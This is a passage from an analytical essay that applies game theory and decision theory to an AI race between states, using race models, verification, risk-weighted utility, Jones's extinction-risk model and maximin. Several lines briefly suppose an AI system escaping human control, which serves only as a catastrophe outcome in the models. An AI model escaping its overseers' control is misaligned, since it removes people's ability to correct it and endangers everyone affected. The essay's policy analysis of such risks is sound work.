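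In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German work on an atomic bomb was still at an early stage. The American project did not slow down. By then it was using about 0.4 per cent of national income, and the war with Japan gave it another purpose. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left because Germany no longer posed a nuclear threat. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested a bomb in July and used two against Japan in August. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the German danger seriously, told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

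The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by falsely boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1961, after satellites had photographed the Soviet launch sites, the United States, which had about 40 of these missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four.

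That discovery didn't stop the build-up either. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, nearly all of them built after it learned that it was ahead. The Soviet Union expanded its own force and overtook the American total by about 1970, though historians disagree about how much of this was a reaction to the United States.

Governments can also underestimate a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite project low priority. So the two cases don't show that a state should always assume its rival is behind, but they do show that a programme can outlive the belief that started it. That makes it risky to race now and plan to stop if the fear turns out to be wrong.

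### When does knowing a rival's progress help?

Better information might have calmed both of those races, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it can also make a race more dangerous. They adapt Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which competitors trade safety for speed, so that the better performer does not always win. *Decisiveness* measures how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. At 50, the same lead makes the state almost certain to win.

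The paper compares three situations: neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when the better performer always wins and enmity is 0.9, meaning that losing is nearly as bad as a disaster.

| What each state knows | Capability between 0 and 1 | Capability between 0 and 2 |
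|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 65% | 30% |
| Both capabilities | 63% | 38% |

When each state knows both capabilities, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between them. If the gap is 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.11 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster is 89 per cent. If the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader can take full precautions and still win. Publishing the gap therefore makes a race safer when one state is far ahead, but more dangerous when the two are close. When capability varies widely, as in the right-hand column, states that know only their own capability do better, because the winner is usually a capable state that felt able to be careful.

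As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, states gain less by cutting corners on safety, and those that know each other's capabilities become careful fastest. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, sharing this information is safer than keeping it secret once decisiveness is below about 6. Showing two close rivals how close they are could therefore be dangerous if a few months' lead in AI would bring dominance, but it would probably help if the link between a lead and dominance is loose.

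These results assume that each state's capability is fixed, that it chooses its level of safety once, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state takes less care, because it bears the full burden of its own caution but controls only part of the risk. The model also assumes that both states are competing, so it covers a state learning its rival's capability, but not learning that the rival is willing to hold back.

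*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race that unfolds over time. Each state's knowledge grows partly by chance, and in each period the state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. Each state can see how much the other knows.

In this model, a close race can be safer than a lopsided one. If enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it will gamble on a dangerous version because that is its only chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the state is hopelessly behind, it doesn't gamble, and the danger rises if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level may not risk cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner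 slightly too far back can win only by cheating.

The apparent conflict with the finding that closeness is dangerous comes from different assumptions. Here, states can wait for safer technology instead of cutting corners, an option that states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model lack. For an American government, the worrying possibility raised by the newer Chinese position is that China is several months behind and thinks defeat would be intolerable. Widening the gap might make such a rival give up or take more risks.

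### What verification is worth

Suppose the security-seeker thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back or race, and can learn for certain through an inspection before it chooses. It will then copy its rival, for an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 26 = 38. Without the inspection, its best choice is to race, which has an expected value of 35.75. The inspection therefore adds only 2.25 points.

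Verification is worth much more if it changes what the rival does than if it only reveals it. If each side holds back because it can check on the other, each gets 50, a gain of 14.25 points. Spying can reveal what a rival is doing, but this kind of mutual restraint requires both states to let themselves be observed.

The checks need not be perfect. Suppose 10 per cent of inspections of a restrained rival wrongly find that it is racing. The table shows how often inspections must detect a racing rival for a clean report to make the state more than 62.5 per cent confident that its rival is restrained.

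| Probability of restraint before the inspection | Share of racing rivals the inspection must catch |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46% |
| 30% | 77% |
| 10% | 94% |

A moderately suspicious government could rely on fairly crude inspections, but a very suspicious government would need excellent ones. This is a reason to begin inspections before relations get worse.

False alarms matter more when inspections are frequent. With a 10 per cent error rate, ten independent inspections of an honest rival have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. If both states raced after the first accusation, the agreement would probably collapse even though neither had cheated. They would need a way to investigate an alarm before acting on it.

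Deciding what to inspect is harder. The collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed on could carry warnings about a dangerous system, but it doesn't let either side check how fast the other is moving.

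The findings on close races suggest that it is more important to check what a rival is doing than how capable its AI is. For example, inspectors might confirm that each country is keeping to a limit on computing power without reporting how good its models are. A state could also open its own laboratories to inspectors first. In a trust dilemma, this could make the rival more willing to hold back, but it might also expose secrets that help the rival catch up.

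## What does risk aversion change?

A state may be risk-averse because further gains are worth less and less to it, or because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates these reasons with two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup, so the second is worth nothing to them. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but cares a lot about being sure of at least one.

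### Values that flatten

The share-seeking state values power in proportion to its amount. Suppose instead that the value of power grows with its square root. Dominance is then worth √100 = 10, balance √50 = 7.07 and catastrophe 0. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.60 × 10 + 0.25 × 7.07 = 7.77, the same as a certain 60.3 on the original scale. Risk aversion therefore lowers the value of racing from 72.5 to 60.3, which is still better than the 50 from holding back.

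A sharper curve can change the decision. With a cube root in place of the square root, the race is worth the same as a certain 50.9. With a fourth root, it is worth the same as a certain 43.1, so the state should hold back.

The security-seeking state values dominance only 5 points more than balance, so its figures already reflect caution. Taking their square roots as well would count that caution twice.

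Flattening values cannot explain every kind of caution. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that using them to explain all caution leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, no matter how rich they were. If they maximise expected value, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

### Extra weight on bad results

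The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule for the second coffee drinker, called risk-weighted expected utility. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) explains it by rearranging the usual expected utility sum. The outcomes are ordered from worst to best, and the sum starts with the value of the worst one, which is the least the chooser can get. It then adds the increase in value from each outcome to the next, multiplied by the probability of doing at least as well as that next outcome.

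The share-seeker racing against a restrained rival gets 0 points in the worst outcome. It has an 85 per cent chance of at least balance, which adds 50 points, and a 60 per cent chance of dominance, which adds another 50. Its ordinary expected value is 0.85 × 50 + 0.60 × 50 = 72.5.

Buchak's rule replaces each probability *p* in this sum with a weight *r*(*p*). If *r*(*p*) = *p*, nothing changes. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an 85 per cent chance of doing better counts as 72 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance as 36 per cent. The race is then worth 0.7225 × 50 + 0.36 × 50 = 54.1. The table compares these methods, with the square-root results converted to sure amounts on the original scale.

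| State and method | Rival holds back: race | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival races: race | Rival races: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-seeking, expected value | 72.5 | 50 | 44 | 18.5 |
| Share-seeking, square-root values | 60.3 | 50 | 27.7 | 13.4 |
| Share-seeking, squared weights | 54.1 | 50 | 20.8 | 9.7 |
| Share-seeking, cubed weights | 41.5 | 50 | 10.9 | 6.8 |
| Security-seeking, squared weights | 37.9 | 50 | 13.6 | 9.7 |

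Squared weights already make the share-seeker very cautious, since an even chance of 100 points becomes worth no more than a sure 25, but the share-seeker still races. With cubed weights, the share-seeker stops racing if the rival holds back, so two such share-seekers would be in a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

If the rival is racing, racing is the better choice in every row of the table. Holding back in that case leads to subordination or catastrophe 75 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for racing. Risk aversion is a reason for restraint only where restraint is safer, which for these two states is only when the rival is restrained too.

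Which act is safer can also depend on how cautious the state is. Against a racing rival, racing makes a bad outcome less likely but raises the chance of catastrophe, the worst outcome, from 15 per cent to 20. If the security-seeker raised probabilities to the fourth power, it would care about almost nothing except avoiding catastrophe, and holding back would be worth slightly more than racing (5.4 against 5.2). The catastrophe-averse state should hold back anyway, but squared weights give it a stronger reason to do so. Against a racing rival, the advantage of holding back grows from 7.5 points to about 21.

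The security-seeker usually doesn't know whether its rival will race or hold back. If the two are equally likely, racing instead of holding back moves 50 percentage points of probability from balance to dominance, and 10 from subordination to catastrophe. By expected value, the gain is worth 2.5 points and the loss 1, so the state should race. With squared weights, the gain is worth 1.25 points and the loss 1.75, so it should hold back. Squaring the weights also reduces the trust it needs before holding back, from 62.5 per cent to about 47 per cent.

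Risk aversion also makes the security-seeker less willing to abandon a fragile balance. Under expected value, it should race against a restrained rival if it sees more than a 15 per cent chance that the balance will later collapse into subordination. With squared weights, it should race only if that chance exceeds about 22 per cent.

### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger a society should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring. In his basic model, a single planner decides how many years to use an advanced AI before switching it off. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction.

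The answer depends on γ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. If a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half of what it was when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3.

The planner compares the growth with the value of the lives at risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by the sums people accept to bear small risks of death. That is about six times a year's consumption. One more year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1 per cent of 6, or 0.06 of a year's consumption, and a gain of 0.10, so the planner starts using AI. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and the planner stops when the ratio reaches 10.

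| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If γ is 1, the planner should accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. But this result depends on the annual risk being 1 per cent. If that risk were 2 per cent, the first year's expected loss (0.12) would exceed its gain (0.10), and the planner should never start, for any of the three values of γ.

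Jones also considers a risk of extinction that people face only once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting, depending on the benefits the AI brings if it works.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same growth, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, the value of consumption has a ceiling. If γ is 2 or 3, that ceiling is not far above the value of life today, so even infinite wealth justifies little danger. When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

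The value of longer lives is not capped in the same way. Longer lives give people more of what extinction would take away, so an AI that halved death rates would justify a much higher risk of extinction. This supports the argument for developing AI quickly for its medical benefits, but only if slower development could not bring most of them. The calculation also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks it is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

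### The same planner with a rival

Jones's planner can end the danger by switching the AI off, which a state with a rival cannot do. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft student thesis, adds the rival by combining Jones's model with Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. Two teams each choose how much AI to use, and the team with the higher sum of initial capability and AI use wins. The loser gets a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption.

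In Currie's main example, γ is 1, the loser keeps 70 per cent, and the leader starts ahead by the equivalent of 1.8 years of AI use. To overtake, the follower would have to add about 1.8 percentage points to the danger. It gives up only when it is so rich that a 30 per cent loss of consumption isn't worth that risk. The leader therefore has to keep using AI until both sides are that rich, which takes about 140 years' worth of use instead of the planner's 40. The chance of survival falls from 67 per cent to 25. (The draft misprints these as 0.67% and 0.25%.)

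Currie's formula also gives results for more cautious teams, but it leaves out the extra economic growth a follower would gain by using more AI to overtake. The last column includes that growth.

| γ | Extinction risk with one planner | With a rival, by Currie's formula | With a rival, including the extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 75% | 91% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 15% |
| 3 | 2% | 7% | 8% |

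Caution still lowers the danger greatly, because a cautious follower gives up sooner. But rivalry leads both sides to bear several times the risk that either would choose alone. A large enough lead solves this problem, because the leader can then choose the planner's level of use without being overtaken. When γ is 1, the required lead is 3.6 years' worth of use by Currie's formula, or about 29 years' worth if the extra growth is included.

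Defeat is fairly mild in this example. If the loser kept only 10 per cent of the winner's consumption, the last column's figure for a γ of 2 would rise from 15 per cent to 35 per cent. Because extra consumption adds less value the more a state already has, poverty is especially bad. A state that fears defeat therefore has a reason to race that gets stronger the more risk-averse it is.

Currie expects the growing danger of each further step to deter a follower more than rising wealth would. Currie also finds it hard to imagine China giving up a race because Americans promised enough wealth for everyone. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The comparison is more useful because it shows that a γ of 2 or 3 does not by itself keep a race as safe as Jones's planner would.

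### When any chance of ruin is decisive

Some value functions have no lower limit. If a state values power by its logarithm, each halving of its power reduces value by the same amount, and having no power is infinitely bad.

If a share-seeker that values power this way faces a restrained rival, racing gives it a 60 per cent chance of one doubling, from balance to dominance, and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The gamble is worth taking only if catastrophe halves the state's power fewer than four times, leaving it with more than a sixteenth of the power it has under balance. If catastrophe leaves the state with nothing, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it gives racing an expected value of minus infinity, which no chance of dominance can offset.

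This argument against racing fails if holding back also carries some chance of catastrophe. Both acts are then worth minus infinity, and the rule cannot rank them, even if one carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin and the other 50 per cent. An infinitely bad outcome also violates *continuity*, one of the four conditions behind the standard defence of expected value.

According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist Martin Weitzman concluded in 2009 that deep uncertainty about a catastrophe justifies aggressive precaution because ordinary expected-value calculations break down. His argument is a good reason to distrust a precise answer, but a state can use it to choose an act only if one act is clearly the more cautious.

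Finite values can still justify great caution. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) gives death a value of 0 and uses what people pay to avoid small risks to work out how much better life is. He notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. A government can use such figures to compare two dangerous options, which it could not do if death were valued at minus infinity.

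### The value of waiting

A state may also hold back because it expects to know more later. In 1994 the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general argument about irreversible investments. Investing now gives up the chance to learn beforehand that the investment is a mistake, so it is sometimes better to wait even if a project's expected value is positive.

Suppose the 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from racing alone reflects ignorance about whether a method of controlling AI works. Suppose also that a year of research would settle the question, and that the rival would hold back during that year. The state could then race if the method works and hold back if it doesn't, which would give it balance instead of catastrophe when the method doesn't work.

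| State | Race now | Never race | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-seeking | 72.5 | 50 | 80 |
| Security-seeking | 45.5 | 50 | 53 |

These are ordinary expected values, so even a risk-neutral state gains by waiting. The security-seeker would never race on what it knows now, but it should race if the research shows that the method works.

The advantage of waiting can quickly disappear when there is a rival. Suppose that the rival might gain dominance during the year, and that racing now would prevent this. For the share-seeker, waiting is then worse than racing now if the chance of losing in that year exceeds 11 per cent. For the security-seeker, the threshold is 17 per cent. Waiting protects the state from a catastrophe but exposes it to a rival's permanent dominance, which is also irreversible.

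Waiting can still have value when there is a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a 2002 study by the economist Helen Weeds, in which two firms compete to invest in research and may both delay if the technology is uncertain enough. In that study, a firm can lose only the money it invests. In Tan's own model, both sides share the losses from a catastrophe, and Tan argues that waiting has almost no value for AGI because a follower suffers from the leader's mistakes anyway.

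But if two states agree to a year's delay and can check that both comply, each can use the year to learn without the danger of losing to the other. The case for a temporary agreement therefore doesn't depend entirely on the case for permanent restraint, and even a share-seeker could accept such an agreement.

### Does caution lead to inconsistent plans?

Buchak's rule can make a state prefer one option before it learns a fact and another afterwards. Suppose the share-seeker with squared weights faces a restrained rival, and there is an even chance that superintelligence is impossible, in which case both racing and holding back lead to balance. Racing then carries a 7.5 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 30 per cent chance of dominance. Racing is worth 0.925² × 50 + 0.30² × 50 = 47.3, so the state should hold back and keep its certain 50.

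If scientists then discover that superintelligence is possible, racing is worth 54.1 and the state should race. If they discover that it is impossible, the choice makes no difference. Neither discovery gives the state a reason to hold back, yet it holds back before it knows which is true. Under the ordinary expected-value rule, racing is better both before and after the discovery that superintelligence is possible.

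The reversal breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, and critics argue that it leaves the chooser worse off. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, describes two ways this could happen. A state that ignored its own future choices would hold back, learn that superintelligence was possible, and then take a loss by changing course. It could have had the same gamble without that loss by racing from the start. A state that foresaw its change of mind would avoid learning the fact. In this example, it would give up as much as 2.7 points to do so, although it could have learned the fact without giving up any points and held back anyway.

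In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak agrees that ignoring one's future choices is irrational, but defends two other ways of planning. A *sophisticated* chooser treats its later decisions as another person's. It cannot choose today to learn the fact and hold back tomorrow, because tomorrow's chooser would race. On this view, the better plan was never available, so the state did not irrationally reject it. A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and keeps to it. It would learn the fact, hold back as planned, and give up nothing.

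Buchak accepts that, even with this reply, someone has to reject risk-weighted expected utility if they think both that people should choose in the sophisticated way and that a person's choices over time must fit together.

A government is much like the sophisticated chooser, because its successors are different people with their own powers. But a government that avoided finding out whether superintelligence was possible would be in danger if its rival found out first. To be resolute, it would need something that binds its successors, such as a treaty that is hard to leave. Without such a constraint, a state that holds back only because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes may start to race as soon as superintelligence looks achievable, and its rival has reason to expect that.

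## What does preparing for the worst case recommend?

The more weight a state gives to bad outcomes, the closer it comes to judging each act only by its worst possible outcome. If Buchak's rule gave no weight to any chance short of certainty, it would become maximin, under which a state chooses the act whose worst outcome is best. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended this rule in 1950, under the name minimax, for decisions with unknown probabilities.

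To use the rule, a government lists the cases that might arise and finds the worst result of each act. The act the rule recommends depends on how the government draws up the list, as the example of the security-seeking state shows.

| What the state counts as a case | Worst result of racing | Worst result of holding back | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's two acts | 26 | 18.5 | Race |
| Final outcomes, if the rival might do either | 0 | 0 | None |
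| Final outcomes, if the rival is sure to race | 0 | 0 | None |
| Final outcomes, if the rival is sure to hold back | 0 | 50 | Hold back |

In the top row, the worst case for either act is that the rival races, and the state does better in that case if it races too. But 26 and 18.5 are averages, calculated from the chances of dominance, subordination and catastrophe. This version of the rule therefore still uses probabilities for those outcomes and leaves out only the probability of the rival's choice.

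The other rows use no probabilities. If the rival might race, either act can lead to catastrophe, so both have a worst result of 0 and comparing their worst results favors neither. If the rival is sure to hold back, only racing can lead to catastrophe, so the state should hold back too.

The recommendation also depends on the state's values. When the cases are the rival's two acts, the share-seeking state should race (44 against 18.5), while the catastrophe-averse state should hold back (−26.5 against −34).

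Both advocates and opponents of racing can appeal to the worst case because each side makes assumptions about part of what is uncertain before looking for it. Advocates tend to imagine a rival that races and ask how to prepare for it. Opponents tend to imagine a system that escapes control and assume that restraint would prevent it.

During the Cold War, people had a similar argument about whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan (1986) objected that no policy offered a choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war, because each carried some chance of both. Similarly, racing to lead in AI and holding back each carry some chance of both domination by a rival and catastrophe.

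### Breaking the tie

A government could try to break the tie by comparing the next-worst results. The economist John Harsanyi (1975) explains in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, favoured this kind of tie-breaker. If two societies are equally good for their worst-off members, Rawls compares the positions of their second-worst-off members, and so on upwards.

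Preparing for the worst case doesn't help much in deciding whether to race. If the rival might either race or hold back, both racing and not racing can end in catastrophe, subordination or balance. The only difference is that racing can also bring dominance. A state that raced for this reason would be choosing based on the best case, which is a strange result for a rule about worst cases.

It makes more sense to compare how likely each act is to end in disaster. Bostrom proposed a rule of this kind, "maxipok", for people trying to do the most good for the world. As Forethought's *Against Maxipok* explains, it tells them to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman reason similarly when they compare a 10 per cent chance of a worst case with a 20 per cent chance.

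The answer now depends on whether subordination is an OK outcome. The table gives the chance of an unacceptable result in the running example.

| What the state finds unacceptable | Rival holds back: race | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival races: race | Rival races: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe only | 15% | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| Catastrophe or subordination | 15% | 0% | 60% | 75% |

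A state that finds only catastrophe unacceptable should hold back regardless of what its rival does. A state that also finds subordination unacceptable should do what its rival does. If it doesn't know what the rival will do, it should hold back only if the rival is more likely than not to hold back.

This rule gives an answer, but it needs the probabilities that maximin was meant to avoid. It also treats all acceptable outcomes as equally good, which is nearly true for the security-seeker but quite wrong for the share-seeker.

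### A range of probabilities

Most governments know something about the probabilities but are not certain of them. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989), offers a version of maximin for this situation. The chooser takes every set of probabilities that seems possible, works out each act's expected value under each set, and judges the act by the lowest figure.

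In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed an experiment with two urns. One holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A bet pays $100 if it correctly predicts the colour of a ball drawn from the chosen urn. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but would rather bet on the first urn than the second. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn can explain this, because if black has less than an even chance, red has more, and betting on red there would be better than betting on the first urn. A set of probabilities can explain it if people judge each bet by its worst case. Someone who thinks black might make up anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent of the second urn will then value a bet on either colour as if it had a 30 per cent chance of winning.

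This pattern violates *independence*, one of the conditions behind expected value. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken that condition. They require only that a preference between two acts survive when the chooser mixes both with the same sure result. They also assume that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to choose a colour has an even chance of winning, whatever is in the second urn. They prove that anyone who meets these and some more familiar conditions, such as *transitivity*, chooses as if comparing each act's lowest expected value over some set of probabilities.

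Suppose the security-seeker thinks the chance of its rival holding back is somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent. Racing and holding back both turn out worse for it when the rival races, so the expected value of each is lowest at 50 per cent. Racing is slightly better at that point, so it should race. If the range were 70 to 90 per cent, it should hold back, because the bottom of the range would be above the usual threshold of 62.5 per cent. Reassuring evidence about the rival can therefore change the decision only by making the worst suspicions less believable.

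Doubt about catastrophe has the opposite effect. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe if both states race, and split the remaining probability equally between dominance and subordination, as in the running example. Racing against a racing rival is then worth

55 × (1 − *c*)/2 + 10 × (1 − *c*)/2 = 32.5(1 − *c*).

Holding back is worth 18.5 if the other figures don't change. Racing is therefore worse when 32.5(1 − *c*) is less than 18.5, which means

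*c* > 1 − 18.5/32.5 ≈ 0.43.

If the state thinks *c* could be anything from 5 to 40 per cent, the lowest value of racing is 19.5, and it should race. If the range extends to 50 per cent, the lowest value is 16.25, and it should hold back, even if it thinks 5 per cent is much more likely than 50.

This calculation favours restraint by letting the danger of a mutual race grow while keeping the danger from a rival racing alone at 15 per cent. A government that is pessimistic about one danger should probably be pessimistic about the other. If the second danger is always three-quarters of the first, as in the running example, and the probabilities of the other outcomes shrink in proportion, the threshold rises from 43 to 66 per cent. If restraint doesn't reduce the danger at all, there is no threshold, and the security-seeker should race however high *c* is.

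The method also has a weakness when advisers disagree about several things at once. Suppose one adviser accepts the figures in the running example and is sure the rival will race. Another is sure the rival will hold back, but thinks that racing alone would carry a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| | First adviser | Second adviser | Lowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 26 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
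| Hold back | 18.5 | 50 | 18.5 |

Maximin recommends racing because it compares only the lowest figures. Yet the first adviser thinks racing would gain only 7.5 points, and the second thinks it would lose 28.6. Minimax regret compares the sizes of these differences, which maximin leaves out.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem also doesn't specify which probabilities a government should include. The set of probabilities in the theorem describes how a person already chooses. A government that included every expert's estimate of the danger would base its decision on the most extreme one, and published estimates go up to 99 per cent. To leave some out, it must judge which are credible, and in this example raising the highest included estimate from 40 to 45 per cent reverses the decision.

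### When is maximin reasonable?

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every decision. Rawls called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances and described three features that make it suitable, which Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted them in 2006 to threats such as climate change and added a fourth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out the result:

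- The chooser cannot know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
- The chooser cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with two options. With the first, a person either gets $100 or is shot. With the second, they get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the shooting is, the second option is clearly better, because its best outcome is only $50 worse and its worst outcome is minor.

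A government considering a race meets the first condition fairly well. It has some evidence about its lead and its rival's conduct, but very little about whether superintelligence would bring dominance or escape control. Sunstein calls this "bounded" uncertainty, in which the chooser can rule out some probabilities but cannot choose among the rest.

The argument works only if the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, and neither act guarantees an acceptable one. Holding back guarantees balance only if the rival also holds back. Otherwise it can end in subordination or catastrophe, as racing can. Rawls's second condition, that the chooser cares little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, also fails, because a state whose guaranteed minimum is catastrophe cares a great deal about doing better. So neither side in the debate can use Rawls's conditions to support its case.

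The conditions fit much better if there is already a reliable agreement to hold back. Keeping the agreement secures balance, or something close to it, while breaking it risks catastrophe. The security-seeker meets the second condition because it would gain only 5 points by dominating, but the share-seeker doesn't, because it would gain 50. But a state cannot choose a reliable agreement by itself, because the rival must also consent.

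Gardiner's fourth condition keeps governments from preparing for every imaginable disaster. Human extinction from AI seems realistic enough to pass, since many researchers in the field give it at least a 10 per cent chance. Subordination is harder to judge. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, a nuclear power might dismiss subordination as unrealistic. Sunstein points out that calling an outcome unrealistic is a judgement about its probability. That judgement matters a lot under maximin, which gives full weight to an outcome that barely passes and ignores one that barely fails.

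Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, raise a similar objection to using Rawls's argument for climate policy. Rawls imagined a single chooser with two well-defined options, one of which had a tolerable worst result. A country that cuts its emissions has no such option, because other countries may not follow, its polluting industries may move abroad, and the measures may carry catastrophic risks of their own. These problems apply at least as strongly to AI, because a state that holds back may also fear that a rival will gain the power to dominate it, a risk that countries do not usually face when they cut emissions and others don't.

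Steigleder and colleagues also note that nobody in Rawls's thought experiment can revise their choice, whereas a state that holds back can speed up later unless a rival has gained dominance.

Sunstein's own test is more flexible. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers far greater gains, and following the rule does not mean giving up too much. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive in some circumstances. A government that followed it could spend so much on a single potential catastrophe that it had nothing left for very bad outcomes that were far more likely.

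Sunstein's test compares how much is at stake on each side, which a government can often estimate even without probabilities. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5, and another 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better. Sunstein would want to know whether the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial or a matter of life and death, and how much the difference between 10 and 15 is worth.

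Sunstein mostly has domestic regulators in mind. A regulator who bans a dangerous product at home removes much of the danger, but a state that stops developing superintelligence still has to live with whatever its rival builds. Stopping and continuing therefore both have terrible worst cases, and Sunstein's first requirement is met only if the state considers one much worse than the other. The catastrophe-averse state considers catastrophe much worse than subordination, but catastrophe can follow either act, so the state still has to ask which act makes catastrophe more likely.

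### Can a worst case be too unlikely to matter?

Harsanyi's best-known objection is that maximin ignores how unlikely the worst case is. He imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a plane, which might crash. Under maximin the person must take the dull job, however safe flying is and however much they want the other one. By the same rule, no one could ever drive over a bridge, because it might collapse.

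The objection applies to both sides of the debate about racing. Suppose the rival is sure to hold back, and racing would bring dominance except for a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. A share-seeker that considered only the worst final outcome would have to hold back, giving up almost 50 points of expected value. Suppose instead that the rival has a 99.9 per cent chance of holding back, and the running example's other figures still apply. A security-seeker that considered only the worse of the rival's two acts would still have to race, losing about 4.5 points of expected value to protect itself against a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rival races.

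Sunstein replies that such examples assume the chooser knows the probabilities, which maximin's defenders deny. Airlines keep records of crashes, so the traveller knows the danger is tiny. In his view, critics who say that maximin requires infinite risk aversion make the same mistake, because a person can refuse to guess a probability without being infinitely averse to risk.

Followers of Savage answer that people always act as if they had assigned probabilities. Sunstein accepts that we can infer probabilities from people's choices, but says we can also infer them from how his two Labradors deal with cars and strangers, and that doesn't mean the dogs have good evidence about the risks. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who doubted that anyone would act on a political scientist's estimate of the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000.

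This defence works only where ignorance is deep, and Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is fairly rare. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of the rule better handles cases between complete ignorance and known probabilities. If the traveller knows that the chance of a crash is somewhere between zero and one in a million, Chicago is still much the better choice even at the worst figure in that range, so the paradox disappears. If the evidence is poor and the range is wide, the traveller becomes more cautious.

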